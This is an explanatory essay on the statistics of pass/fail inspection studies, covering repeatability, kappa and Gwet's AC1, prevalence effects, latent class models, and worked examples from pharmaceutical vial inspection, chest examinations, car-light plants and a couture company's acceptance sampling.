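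Reject-zone efficiency also has a loophole, because a machine that rejects everything scores 100%. Knapp and Kushner therefore used a second criterion, the cost of labour and of good product rejected by mistake. Current limits on false rejections vary. *Visual Inspection of Injectable Products* (Shabushnig, 2022), a consultant's training slides, allows inspectors 5%. *Visual Inspection of Sterile Products* (IPA, 2023), a best-practice document from an Indian drug manufacturers' group, allows a machine 2.5% in its final trial on real product.

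### From rejection probability to agreement

Suppose an inspector rejects a certain vial with probability p, and one look does not influence the next. Two looks agree if both reject the vial, which has probability p × p, or if both pass it, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So

Pr(two looks agree) = p² + (1 − p)².

| Rejection probability | Two looks agree |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.70 (or 0.30) | 58% |
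| 0.88 (or 0.12) | 79% |
| 0.95 (or 0.05) | 90.5% |
| 0.99 (or 0.01) | 98% |

At the edge of the reject zone, two inspections of the same vial agree only slightly more often than two coin tosses. For 95% agreement, the rejection probability has to be above 97.4% or below 2.6%. An inspector whose verdicts match on 80% of difficult vials is not necessarily careless, because a constant rejection probability of 88% produces roughly that level of agreement.

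Two inspectors who reject a vial with probabilities p₁ and p₂ agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If one rejects it 90% of the time and the other 10%, each agrees with their own earlier verdict 82% of the time, but they agree with each other only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). When inspectors have different ideas of what counts as a defect, repeatability can therefore be good even though reproducibility is far worse than coin tossing would give.

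On any one vial, the average of the two inspectors' self-agreement exceeds their agreement with each other by (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities of rejecting it. Here the gap is 0.8² = 0.64, the difference between 82% and 18%. If both inspectors have the same rejection probability, the gap is zero, and all their disagreement comes from the variation in each inspector's own judgments. When a study reports both repeatability and reproducibility, readers can use the gap to tell whether inspectors apply different standards, provided each trial is independent of the last.

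Pooling the fifty verdicts loses this information. Consider two vials that five inspectors reject on 30 of 50 looks. Three inspectors reject the first vial every time and two never do, while each inspector rejects the second vial six times in ten. Both vials score 60% and fall into the grey zone. The inspectors need to agree on what to reject in the first case, while better lighting or a longer look might help in the second. Each inspector's total is enough to show the difference, and keeping these totals takes no extra work.

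Jambon, Forat and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, report data from a hospital in Lyon. An automated system inspected 16 vials, eight of 50 ml and eight of 10 ml, 30 times each. It misjudged three of the 50 ml vials in 43%, 50% and 70% of inspections. The vial with the 50% error rate had no defect, so the system wrongly rejected it half the time.

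The error rates for each vial make it possible to estimate how often two of the machine's looks would agree:

| | Correct verdicts | Two looks agree (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ml vials | 78% | 79% |
| 10 ml vials | 25% | 83% |

The machine was slightly more consistent on the small vials, where three-quarters of its results were wrong. It missed the glass and stopper fragments in three of these vials on all 30 inspections, so its results for those three were perfectly consistent.

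Three technicians, by contrast, judged all 16 vials correctly, both by hand and with a semi-automated viewer. But they looked at each vial only once with each method, so the study did not measure their repeatability with either. They had also trained on the library of vials that the 16 came from, and may have recognised some of them.

### A "good" vial rejected eight times out of nine

Inspecting each vial fifty times takes a lot of work, and Das (2020), in *Evaluation of Visual Inspection in Parenteral Products*, recommends the usual three-trial attribute agreement study instead. In the paper's example, three inspectors each judge the same 100 vials, 80 good and 20 bad, on three different days. Das calls this a "scenario" and names no plant, so the figures are best treated as illustrative.

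Of the 900 verdicts, 862 (95.8%) matched the reference, just above the 95% that Das requires. The inspectors rejected good vials on 33 of 720 looks (4.6%) and passed bad ones on 5 of 180 (2.8%). Inspector 1 was right on 280 of 300 looks (93.3%) and so needs retraining. The reference lists vial 11 as good, but the inspectors rejected it on eight of nine looks, which accounts for 8 of the study's 38 errors.

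Das interprets this as a borderline case and recommends that the evaluators inspect the vial again to find the discrepancy and "preferably replace it with a prominent good vial" in future trials. Inspecting it again is sensible. But if they replace it and inspectors always pass the new vial, correct verdicts would rise from 862 to 870, accuracy would rise from 95.8% to 96.7%, and false rejections would fall from 4.6% to 3.5%, even though the inspectors would be no better than before.

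Replacing vial 11 could also change whether an individual inspector passes. Das wants the lower end of an inspector's 95% confidence interval to be at least 90%, and for inspector 1 on good vials it is 88.9%. Inspectors wrongly rejected vial 11 in eight of nine looks, so inspector 1 must have rejected it two or three times. Without those errors, the lower end would be 89.9% or 90.4%, although overall accuracy would still be below 95%.

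Vial 11 doesn't look very borderline either. Inspectors rejected it on eight of nine looks. A vial with a 50% chance of rejection on each look would be rejected at least that often only 2% of the time. Vial 11's 89% rejection rate would put it in Knapp's reject zone, among the vials that a machine has to catch. Nine looks are too few to be sure, since a vial at the top of the grey zone, with a rejection probability of 0.69, would be rejected at least eight times about 18% of the time. But the inspectors falsely rejected the other good vials on only 3.5% of looks, so vial 11 must differ from them in some way that three people could see on three different days.

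The reference decision may be wrong. Expert inspectors classified the vials before the study, and Das does not say how many times they looked. An expert who looks once at a vial with a rejection probability of 0.7 has a 30% chance of calling it good. If the vial does contain a particle, the reference should be changed. Eight errors then become correct verdicts, and the one acceptance becomes a miss. Accuracy rises to 869 out of 900, or 96.6%, nearly the same as after replacing the vial, but the miss rate also rises, from 2.8% to 3.2% (6 of 189).

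The vial may instead be good, with a bubble or a harmless mark on the glass that all three inspectors take for a defect. In that case the errors are real, and the inspectors will probably reject similar vials in production. The team would want to keep the vial in the test until retraining corrects the mistake. Opening the vial and filtering its contents could show which explanation is right, but would destroy the vial. If the team replaced it without finding out, they would lose the most informative result in the study.

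Das attributes errors on the other vials to the inspectors because each vial's error rate was below 50%. This reasoning is backwards for borderline vials. A vial that inspectors misjudge on four of nine looks (44%) is closer to an even split than vial 11, so its errors may have more to do with the vial than with the inspectors. Das also claims that Knapp's method can only be used to attribute errors to inspectors or machines, but the method begins by measuring how hard each container is to judge.

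### Test kits without grey vials

Replacing vial 11 would remove one awkward item after the fact, whereas IPA's instructions exclude the whole grey zone in advance. Two senior inspectors each judge 350 numbered containers ten times. The team then picks 125 defective units with rejection probabilities of at least 0.7, about half with particles and half with faults in the container or its closure. It adds defect-free units and uses the resulting kit to qualify new inspectors. AIAG's fifty-part study, by contrast, deliberately includes parts near the limits.

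A reasonable argument for leaving the grey vials out is that when experienced inspectors split evenly on a vial, a trainee who judges it once is marked right or wrong mostly by luck. The test is mainly meant to find out whether the trainee catches serious defects, and the grey vials add noise to the result.

Without grey-zone vials, the kit can no longer show how consistent inspectors are across the full range of vials. If rejection probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, two looks at the same vial would agree 67% of the time on average. Removing the grey zone raises that figure to 76% for the same inspectors. Production will have its own mix, probably with far more clearly good vials, but inspectors there will still have to decide about the grey ones.

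IPA's pass mark gives whoever assembles the kit a reason to make it even easier. Under IPA's flow chart, a trainee qualifies by identifying all the rejects and all the good units, and is disqualified after failing three times. Someone with a 99% chance of catching each of the 125 defective units would find them all only 28% of the time, and would succeed within three attempts about 63% of the time. If the 62 vials with particles had an average rejection probability of 88%, which IPA's rule for choosing them allows, the chance of catching all of them in one pass would be less than 1 in 2,000. Trainees could pass regularly only if nearly every defect in the kit were unmistakable. *Considerations for Design and Use of Container Challenge Sets* (Melchore and Berdovich, 2012) calls a well-designed test set the cornerstone of qualifying any inspection method, and a perfect score on a kit of gross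 defects would be weak evidence of a trainee's skill.

A plant could keep the grey vials and score them as a group, since no single verdict on them is right or wrong. Suppose the kit has 20 vials that qualified inspectors reject half the time. A trainee with the same standards should reject about ten, and would reject four or fewer less than 1% of the time. A trainee who rejects that few is probably more lenient than the qualified inspectors. That trainee might still catch every gross defect in the kit, so a test without grey vials would miss the difference.

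## Physicians' chest examinations and the limits of kappa

A plant can open a suspect vial to find out whether it contains a particle, but a physician who taps and listens to a chest often has no such check. Studies of these examinations mostly compare physicians with each other and report a kappa. In 1988 Spiteri, Cook and Clarke published one in *The Lancet*, in which each of 24 patients saw four physicians. One of the signs was an increased percussion note, an unusually hollow sound when the physician taps the chest. Erdmann and colleagues reanalyse the verdicts on this sign to show how much kappa depends on the choice of patients:

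| Physicians who found the sign | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 16 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

### Fleiss's kappa for the chest sign

With four verdicts per patient, the study needs Fleiss's version of kappa, which compares every pair of verdicts on the same patient. The observed agreement is

p<sub>o</sub> = Σ N<sub>ik</sub>(N<sub>ik</sub> − 1) / [n r (r − 1)]

where n is the number of patients, r is the number of physicians who examined each patient, and N<sub>ik</sub> is how many of them put patient i in category k. The sum runs over all patients and both categories (sign present and sign absent).

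The formula counts each pair of physicians in both orders, but counting each pair once is easier and gives the same result. Four physicians make six pairs per patient. All six pairs match if nobody found the sign or everybody did, three match if one physician found it, and two match if two did. That makes 16 × 6 + 5 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 125 matching pairs out of 144, so p<sub>o</sub> = 0.868.

For the chance term, Fleiss pools all 96 verdicts. The physicians reported the sign 15 times and its absence 81 times. Two verdicts drawn at random from the pool would match with probability

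p<sub>e</sub> = (15/96)² + (81/96)² = 0.736,

and κ = (0.868 − 0.736) / (1 − 0.736) = 0.50.

Pooling treats the physicians as interchangeable, whereas Cohen's version uses each appraiser's own rate. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out this difference for two raters. The effect on chance agreement is usually small. If one appraiser rejects 20% of parts and another 40%, chance agreement is 56% with separate rates and 58% with pooled ones. But pooling also hides who disagreed. Only one physician reported the sign in each of five patients. In a study where the same four physicians saw every patient, one physician with a lower threshold than the others could have made all five reports, and kappa would still be 0.50.

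The 0.50 means that when one physician reported the sign, the chance that another would report it in the same patient rose halfway from the overall rate to 100%. Physicians reported the sign in 15.6% of all examinations. When one physician had reported it, another, picked at random, reported it in the same patient 58% of the time (26 of 45 comparisons).

Nearly all of that rise comes from the two patients in whom all four physicians found the sign. Kappa drops to 0.35 without one of them and to 0.02 without both, although removing both lowers percent agreement only from 86.8% to 85.6%. Recomputing kappa with each patient left out in turn gives a standard error of about 0.25, so a 95% interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

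Kappa is often this fragile when few cases are positive. Erdmann and colleagues cite an example with two appraisers and 100 subjects where changing one verdict lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. This happens if the appraisers agree on one positive and 99 negatives, and then one appraiser changes a negative to a positive. If one appraiser instead calls the positive subject negative, kappa falls to zero. They also discuss a published study in which four endoscopists rated videos of 51 patients and reached a kappa of 0.36 for one finding. If 5% of the patients truly had it, the true kappa could have been between 0.09 and 0.79.

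### How prevalence changes kappa

To separate the physicians' skill from the mix of patients, Erdmann and colleagues assume that 10% of patients truly have the chest sign, and that physicians miss it in 8% of those patients and report it in 7% of the others. These values are illustrative, but they fit well. They give expected counts of about 16.2, 4.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.7 patients in the five columns of the table above.

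If each verdict depends only on whether the sign is truly present, kappa follows from the prevalence π, the miss rate a and the false-alarm rate b:

κ = π(1 − π)(1 − a − b)² / [q(1 − q)], with q = π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b.

Here q is the share of all verdicts that are positive. At 10% prevalence, q is 0.155 and κ = 0.09 × 0.85² / (0.155 × 0.845) = 0.50. If the same physicians, with the same error rates, examine people of whom only 1% have the sign, q falls to 0.0785 and kappa falls to 0.10.

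The same thing happens to a factory inspector who is right 95% of the time on good parts and on bad ones:

| Prevalence of bad parts | Two looks agree | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 90.5% | 64.6% | 0.73 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 75.9% | 0.61 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 82.8% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 0.14 |

On the usual grading scale, this inspector is excellent in the first row and poor in the last. At 1% prevalence, the inspector rejects 5.9% of all parts. Most of those rejections are false alarms spread over many good parts, and the inspector seldom rejects the same good part on a second look.

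Near the bottom of the table, kappa is also more sensitive to prevalence than to the inspector's miss rate. If prevalence doubles from 1% to 2%, kappa rises from 0.14 to 0.25. If the inspector instead cuts the miss rate from 5% to 1%, a large improvement for the customer, kappa rises only to 0.16. With so few bad parts, almost all the agreement is about good ones, and kappa measures little besides false alarms. Erdmann and colleagues therefore advise against kappa when prevalence is very uneven. They also reject comparisons between kappas from different procedures, because the level of agreement that counts as zero depends on each procedure's mix of verdicts.

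### The dispute over enriched samples

Erdmann and colleagues' demand for random samples follows from this table. A study set that is half defective would give the 95%-accurate inspector a kappa of 0.81, whatever the factory's actual defect rate. Kappa would be biased, although percent agreement would be correct because the inspector is equally consistent on good and bad parts. Several papers on kappa nevertheless recommend balanced sets. The chest study may have a similar problem, since most of the patients had respiratory disorders and all had "stable well-defined features". We can infer little from its kappa about how physicians would agree on patients in a general practice.

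But a random sample from a good process contains hardly any bad parts. At 1% prevalence, 200 random parts include two bad ones on average and none at all 13% of the time, so the study cannot estimate a miss rate. Danila, MacKay and Steiner (2014), in their *Discussion of “The Statistical Evaluation of Categorical Measurements”*, recommend drawing parts from those that the inspection has already rejected, where bad parts are more common. A sample enriched with bad parts gives a misleading kappa, but it can still estimate the miss and false-alarm rates, because the miss rate uses only bad parts and the false-alarm rate only good ones. With 100 bad and 100 good parts, the inspector in the table would have miss and false-alarm rates of about 5% each. The factory can then put those rates and its real prevalence of 1% into the formula to get the right kappa, 0.14. The same figures also predict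 50 misses and 4,950 false alarms per 100,000 parts produced, which is more useful to know than kappa.

Weighting by prevalence works only if the bad parts in the study resemble the bad parts in production, and likewise for the good parts. Suppose an inspector misses 1% of clearly bad parts and 40% of borderline bad parts. If one bad part in ten is borderline in production, the miss rate there is 4.9%. If the organisers make half of the study's bad parts borderline, the measured miss rate is 20.5%, and weighting by prevalence does not correct it. The car-industry manual's set has this defect because borderline parts were added on purpose. Organisers could estimate the miss rate for each kind of bad part and weight those rates as well, but they would need to know how common each kind is in production. A plant that can measure its parts may know this, but a hospital or a plant looking for scratches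 probably doesn't.

So Erdmann and colleagues seem right about kappa, and the reply is right about error rates as long as the sample is random within each class. Random sampling is difficult in either case. De Mast, Erdmann and Van Wieringen (2011), in *Measurement system analysis for binary inspection*, concede that for most methods it is unclear how to obtain a random sample from the relevant population. It can also be hard to say what the relevant population is. Erdmann and colleagues describe a method for judging whether a drug had caused a patient's reaction. Its developers tested it on 63 cases from prestigious journals but meant it for ordinary clinics, where the cases are presumably less striking.

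### Gwet's coefficient and the case for keeping kappa

When a study has reference decisions, Erdmann and colleagues would drop kappa and report the two error rates. When it has none, one option they suggest is to fix kappa's chance term at one half for two categories, which makes the coefficient 2p<sub>o</sub> − 1. The coefficient is then 0.74 for the chest data, and it is 0.81 for the 95%-accurate inspector at every prevalence.

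Gwet's coefficient, AC1, is more widely used. Its chance term is

p<sub>e</sub> = [1 / (K − 1)] Σ π<sub>k</sub>(1 − π<sub>k</sub>)

where K is the number of categories and π<sub>k</sub> is the share of all verdicts in category k. For the chest sign this is 2 × 0.156 × 0.844 = 0.264, and AC1 = (0.868 − 0.264) / (1 − 0.264) = 0.82. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this chance term can never exceed 0.5. With two categories it is exactly one minus the chance term in Fleiss's kappa. As the verdicts become more lopsided, Fleiss's formula attributes more of the agreement to chance and Gwet's attributes less.

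The same 125 matching pairs therefore give 0.50 or 0.82, depending on the coefficient. Landis and Koch's scale for kappa, which they admitted was arbitrary, labels 0.50 "moderate" and 0.82 "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients are not comparable and that the kappa scale is inappropriate for AC1. Researchers still apply the same cut-offs to both. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how physicians read scans of artificial hips and knees, counts 0.80 or more as excellent for either coefficient.

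AC1 has a serious weakness of its own. If two inspectors reject 2% of parts at random without looking at them, their verdicts match 96% of the time. AC1 is also 0.96, and the version with chance fixed at one half is 0.92, while kappa is zero. A factory that inspects mostly good parts has to worry about inspectors who pass nearly everything, and the other coefficients would not reveal this problem. An article in Quality Magazine defends kappa for this reason, arguing that relying on raw agreement alone can let an unreliable inspection into production.

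A second chest study shows why some allowance for chance is useful. In *Observer variability in the pulmonary examination*, two medical students and two lung specialists, all blindfolded, examined 31 patients twice. They repeated their own findings 74% to 89% of the time, and kappa between examiners ranged from 0.20 to 0.49. The students were significantly more self-consistent than the specialists, but they also recorded abnormalities more often, in 74% of observations compared with 55%. An examiner who recorded abnormalities at random would repeat their own findings 62% of the time at the students' rate and 50% at the specialists' rate. The students' greater consistency may therefore come partly from recording abnormalities so often.

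Kappa's dependence on prevalence is also less paradoxical than it looks. With the error rates assumed for the percussion note, a second physician confirms a positive finding 57% of the time when 10% of patients have the sign, and 17% of the time when 1% do. The physicians are equally skilled in both cases, but a positive finding is less repeatable when the sign is rare, which matters to anyone who has to act on it. Erdmann and colleagues therefore accept kappa as a measure of reliability in a stated population but reject it as a grade for the procedure itself. Kappa seems worth reporting on those terms, along with the full table of verdicts and the prevalence, which readers need to interpret it.

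### Estimating error rates without a reference

None of these coefficients gives the miss rate. A latent class model is used to estimate it from repeated verdicts alone. The model assumes that each part is truly good or truly bad, though nobody observes which, and is fitted by finding the proportion of bad parts and the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. Van Wieringen and Van den Heuvel (2005), in *A Comparison of Methods for the Evaluation of Binary Measurement Systems*, judged it the most promising method for pass/fail inspection. Van Wieringen and De Mast (2008), in *Measurement system analysis for binary data*, developed estimators and gave advice on sample sizes.

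If one appraiser looks at each part r times, the chance of s rejections is

Pr(s) = C(r, s) × [π(1 − a)<sup>s</sup> a<sup>r−s</sup> + (1 − π) b<sup>s</sup>(1 − b)<sup>r−s</sup>]

where C(r, s) is the number of ways to arrange s rejections among r looks. The first term in the brackets covers bad parts and the second covers good ones. There are three unknowns: π, a and b. Two looks produce only three possible results (no rejections, one or two), and their shares add up to 100%, so the data supply just two independent numbers.

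With only two looks at each part, two different factories can produce identical results. In one, half the parts are bad and both error rates are 10%. In the other, 40% are bad, the miss rate is 1% and the false-alarm rate is 17.3%. In both, two looks give two rejections on 41% of parts, two passes on 41% and a split on 18%. A third look separates them, because the appraiser rejects 36.5% of parts all three times in the first factory and 39.1% in the second. The model also requires the assumption that the appraiser rejects bad parts more often than good ones. Without it, either of the model's two groups could be the bad one.

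The formula multiplies probabilities as if each look at a bad part were a fresh draw with the same miss rate. Parts that vary in difficulty violate this assumption. Suppose 10% of parts are bad, half of them obvious (the appraiser rejects them 99% of the time) and half borderline (50%), and the appraiser rejects good parts 2% of the time. Fitting the model to three looks at a very large number of such parts gives these answers:

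| | True value | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad parts | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Miss rate | 25.5% | 10.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The estimated miss rate is less than half the true one. The model has two groups but the factory has three kinds of part, so the model in effect counts many of the borderline bad parts as good ones that the appraiser sometimes rejects by mistake. Checking the model's fit would not reveal this error, because the model has three unknowns and three numbers to match, and so reproduces the three-look results exactly.

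De Mast and colleagues note that the problem is inherent whenever a pass/fail limit is applied to a continuous quality such as size. It can also arise with yes/no defects. Erdmann and De Mast (2012), in *Assessment of binary inspection with a hybrid measurand*, study the inspection of laptop screens for scratches, where a screen either has a scratch or doesn't, but the scratches differ.

### Letting the difficulty vary

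In *Assessing a Binary Measurement System with Varying Misclassification Rates*, Danila, Steiner and MacKay (2012) give every part its own error rate. Bad parts draw their miss rates from one beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and good parts draw their false-alarm rates from another. Within each class, the number of rejections per part then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The two means, the two spreads and the prevalence make five unknowns, so the model requires at least five inspections of each part, though they recommend ten.

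A random sample still works badly. In their simulations, estimates of the miss rate had relatively large biases even with 500 to 2,000 random parts inspected ten times each, especially when 95% of parts were good. They therefore take parts from the reject bin. These parts are not typical, because each has already failed once. In the earlier example with 4.9% misses, the bad parts in the bin are the easier ones to catch, and the inspector would miss only 3.5% of them on a second look. The calculation allows for this by including the first rejection in each part's record. It also uses the overall pass rate, which most plants record anyway.

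Their worked example uses invented data for a real setting, the automated inspection of blank credit cards. The system had passed 1,734 of the last 2,000 cards. Of 200 rejected cards re-inspected ten times each, 63 passed at most once, 97 passed nine or ten times, and 40 passed two to eight times. From these results, the model estimates a miss rate of 6.9%, a false-alarm rate of 8.4% and a 5% share of bad cards, which implies that about 63% of the rejected cards were good. They found that, in the worst case, a study needs at least 250 parts to keep the uncertainty in the miss rate below half its value. At ten inspections per part, that makes 2,500 inspections, compared with 150 per appraiser in the car manual's example.

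Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods*, use the beta-binomial distribution, in which each laboratory has its own probability of detecting what it is testing for and these probabilities follow a beta distribution. If two laboratories detect a contaminant 90% and 70% of the time, the average variance within a laboratory is (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15, and the variance between their detection rates is 0.01. The within-laboratory variance corresponds to repeatability, and the sum of the two, 0.16, corresponds to reproducibility. The between-laboratory variance looks small even though one laboratory misses contaminated samples three times as often as the other.

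Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the independence assumption in a setting where repeated judgments are easy to collect. Seven fairly small language models judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item, for 52,500 verdicts in all. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten verdicts with correlation ρ carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones, here between 1.07 and 1.81. More verdicts hardly help, because any number of them carries no more information than 1/ρ independent ones.

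Zhang and Martinez also checked their estimates against human labels. The ordinary latent class model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, the same direction of error as in the table above. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value computed from the human labels. A beta-binomial version with one shared correlation raised the coverage to 90% on the balanced half. That version has four unknowns, but four verdicts per item can still leave two solutions, so it generally needs five verdicts.

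But the beta curve is itself an assumption. Danila and colleagues cite work by Albert and Dodd showing that estimates can be badly biased if the true spread of difficulty has a different shape, and that it is often impossible to tell from the data which shape is right. De Mast, who helped develop the simple model for industry, later co-wrote *The Statistical Evaluation of Categorical Measurements* (2014), which criticises most current techniques for relying on simplistic ideas of what lies behind a category. Akkerhuis (2016) proves in *Measurement system analysis for binary tests* that, without a reference, the miss and false-alarm rates can be estimated only under unrealistically strict assumptions. Repeated verdicts contain information about the random part of error but not the systematic part. The hospital machine that missed the fragments in three vials on all 30 inspections made purely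 systematic errors, and a latent class model would most likely count those vials as good and the machine's verdicts as correct.

The most practical remedy is to check some of the parts against a true reference. Danila and colleagues report Albert and Dodd's finding that doing this for a random subset makes different latent class models much less sensitive to the assumed curve. For cases where no true reference exists, Boyles proposed in 2001 adding a second inspection system with known error rates. For the chest sign, that might be a physician whose findings had been checked against scans.

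## Factory inspectors in published plant studies

A factory that inspects lamps or coats by eye can usually ask an expert to decide which pieces are defective, so a plant study can report misses and false alarms as well as agreement. Such studies are routine in the car industry. *MSA for Attribute Characteristics in the Automotive Industry* (2023) describes the kappa method as part of the procedure for approving a supplier's parts. Most of the results presumably stay in the approval files and are not published.

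### Starting from the errors

Knop (2020), in *Analysis Procedure of Inspection Errors Based on MSA Attribute Study Data Set*, combines kappa with the car-industry manual's other three measures (effectiveness, miss rate and false-alarm rate). Knop objects to the usual procedure, in which a team calculates these figures and does nothing more if they are all satisfactory, and wants the team to investigate every wrong verdict. The team investigates misses before false alarms, because a missed defect can reach a customer and lead to a complaint, a lost contract or an injury. Within each group, it starts with the part that was misjudged most often and looks for the root cause.

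Knop's paper reuses the manual's data on fifty parts, so it adds no new inspectors, but the procedure can be tried on those data. Parts 22 and 34 come first because the appraisers passed each of these bad parts in four of nine inspections. Part 26 follows with two misses, then parts 12 and 30 with one each. The false alarms come next, starting with parts 6 and 21, good parts that the appraisers rejected four times each.

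This order puts part 22, whose reference decision is doubtful, near the top of the list, so the team would need to check that decision before retraining anyone. Investigating every error seems excessive. An inspector with a 5% chance of error on each look has a 37% chance of making at least one error in nine looks, so the one wrong verdict on part 12 may have no particular cause.

A structured search for causes makes more sense for larger problems. Knop and Mielczarek (2018), in *Using 5W-1H and 4M Methods to Analyse and Solve the Problem*, studied inspectors who inconsistently judged the chamber gaps of an electric switch. They used one sheet of questions (who, what, when, where, why and how) and another that sorts possible causes into people, machines, materials and methods.

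### Thirty daytime running lights

Simion (2019), in *Measurement system analysis by attribute, an effective tool to ensure the quality*, reports the counts from a car-parts supplier near Sibiu, Romania. The plant made daytime running lights, and its audits of finished lights often found scratches, black dots and foreign bodies inside. It had a second inspection point, the "Quality Wall", but wanted to send lights straight from the assembly line to the customer, so it needed to know whether it could rely solely on the inspectors at the last workplace on the line.

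Three inspectors judged 30 lights twice each, and an expert supplied the reference decisions. Simion's percentages imply that 14 lights were good and 16 were bad.

| Number of lights (of 30) | Inspector 1 | Inspector 2 | Inspector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict both times | 27 (90%) | 25 (83%) | 25 (83%) |
| Right both times | 24 (80%) | 17 (57%) | 21 (70%) |
| Good light rejected both times | 2 | 3 | 2 |
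| Bad light passed both times | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Two different verdicts | 3 | 5 | 5 |

All six verdicts agreed on only 11 of the 30 lights (37%), and on those 11 they were right.

Inspectors agreed with themselves on 83% to 90% of the lights, partly because they repeated their mistakes. Of the 180 verdicts, 43 were wrong, and 30 of those were on lights that the same inspector got wrong both times, so a second look by the same person would have corrected little. Inspector 2 was wrong on 21 of 60 looks, or 35%. If those errors had fallen at random, inspector 2's two verdicts would have matched on about 55% of the lights, well below the actual 83%. Inspector 2 seems to have had a fairly stable idea of what counted as a defect that differed from the expert's.

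The inspectors did not all make the same mistakes, however. If their errors had been independent, about 9.5 lights would have received six correct verdicts, close to the actual 11. The same calculation for the car manual's three appraisers gives 30 parts with nine correct verdicts, but there were 39, because the appraisers' errors fell on the same few borderline parts. The errors at the Sibiu plant therefore probably came more from the inspectors' differing standards or attention than from a few very difficult lights. Training has a better chance of fixing that, although 30 lights are too few to be sure.

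Simion's miss figures are also too low for a line where each light gets only one look. Simion counts a miss only when the inspector passed a bad light both times, and puts lights that got one verdict of each kind in a separate "mixed" column. If each look is counted separately, inspector 2's miss rate was between 31% and 47%, depending on how many of the five mixed lights were bad. The range is 6% to 16% for inspector 1 and 13% to 28% for inspector 3. All of these rates are above the manual's 5% limit.

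Simion rates all three inspectors as unacceptable against the reference, although inspector 1's score of 80% is exactly on the boundary. With only thirty lights in the study, the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 61% to 92%, so inspector 1 could belong in any of the grades. Inspector 2's interval, 37% to 75%, is entirely below the boundary, so the sample was large enough to show that this inspector was doing badly.

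### The same lights after training

The plant improved its display panel of sample lights to show the most common types of defect. It also trained all the inspectors in the specification and discussed the requirements with them. In the following weeks, the inspectors judged 20 of the original 30 lights again, twice each.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict both times | 90%, 83%, 83% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
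| Right both times | 80%, 57%, 70% | 100%, 95%, 100% |
| All six verdicts agree | 11 of 30 | 19 of 20 |

The only remaining error was a good light that inspector 2 rejected both times.

Simion does not explain how the plant chose the 20 lights. Judging from the percentages, it left out three good ones and seven bad ones. An easier set could have produced some of the improvement, but not all of it. In the first study, inspectors misjudged 19 lights at least once. Even if the plant had left out ten of those, nine would have remained, and after training inspectors misjudged only one light.

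It is less clear that the inspectors would have done as well on other lights. They had already seen these twice and may have learned to recognise particular scratches and dots during or after the training. No untrained group judged the lights again for comparison. New lights would have better tested whether the inspectors had learned the standard itself.

*Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* offers some further evidence that correction helps. It describes a trial with nine inspectors on an advanced course in non-destructive testing, which looks for flaws without damaging the part. After each image, the training software could show them their hits, misses and false calls. This feedback seemed to improve their detection of flaws quickly, but the paper says the result needs confirmation because the group was so small. The trial measured detection, not agreement, so it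 supports the Sibiu result only indirectly.

Simion concludes from the second study that there is no risk of sending bad lights to the customer, but nine bad lights are far too few to support that. An inspector who always misses one kind of bad light that makes up 10% of all bad lights would still have a 39% chance of judging nine randomly chosen ones correctly. To show with 95% confidence that an inspector misses fewer than 2% of bad lights, the inspector would have to catch about 149 in a row. I would not remove a second inspection based on this study.

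### Several inspectors and one small lot

Some companies have several people inspect the same pieces and must then combine their verdicts into one decision. In *Acceptance sampling with multiple inspectors*, Franceschini, Maisano and Mastrogiacomo (2025) studied a couture company in northern Italy with fewer than fifty employees, whose garments sell for tens of thousands of euros each. Two to five inspectors judge the same few garments from each lot without seeing each other's verdicts. The company accepts the lot if at most one of these garments is defective. Otherwise, it inspects the rest of the lot and repairs any defects it finds.

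In one lot of 12 garments, five inspectors judged a sample of three:

| | Garment 1 | Garment 2 | Garment 3 | Inspector's decision on the lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | Pass | Pass | Reject | Accept |
| Inspector 2 | Pass | Reject | Pass | Accept |
| Inspector 3 | Reject | Pass | Pass | Accept |
| Inspector 4 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Inspector 5 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
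| Majority | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The same 15 verdicts lead to opposite decisions depending on how the company combines them. If each inspector first decides on the lot and the majority wins, the company accepts it by three votes to two. If the majority first decides on each garment, all three garments count as defective and the company rejects the lot.

Changing one or two judgments would reverse either result. If inspector 1 had also rejected garment 1, that inspector would have found two defective garments and voted against the lot, which would have failed three votes to two. Under the garment-by-garment method, the lot would have passed if inspector 4 had accepted garments 1 and 2.

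Franceschini and colleagues applied six ways of combining verdicts to seven real lots from a two-month period. Some of the methods require unanimity, and some ignore the limit of one defective garment and depend only on whether most garments passed.

| Lot | Inspectors | Garments judged | Gwet's coefficient | Methods that accept | Methods that reject | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 3 | 0.74 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
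| b | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| d | 3 | 5 | 0.23 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| e | 5 | 3 | −0.15 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
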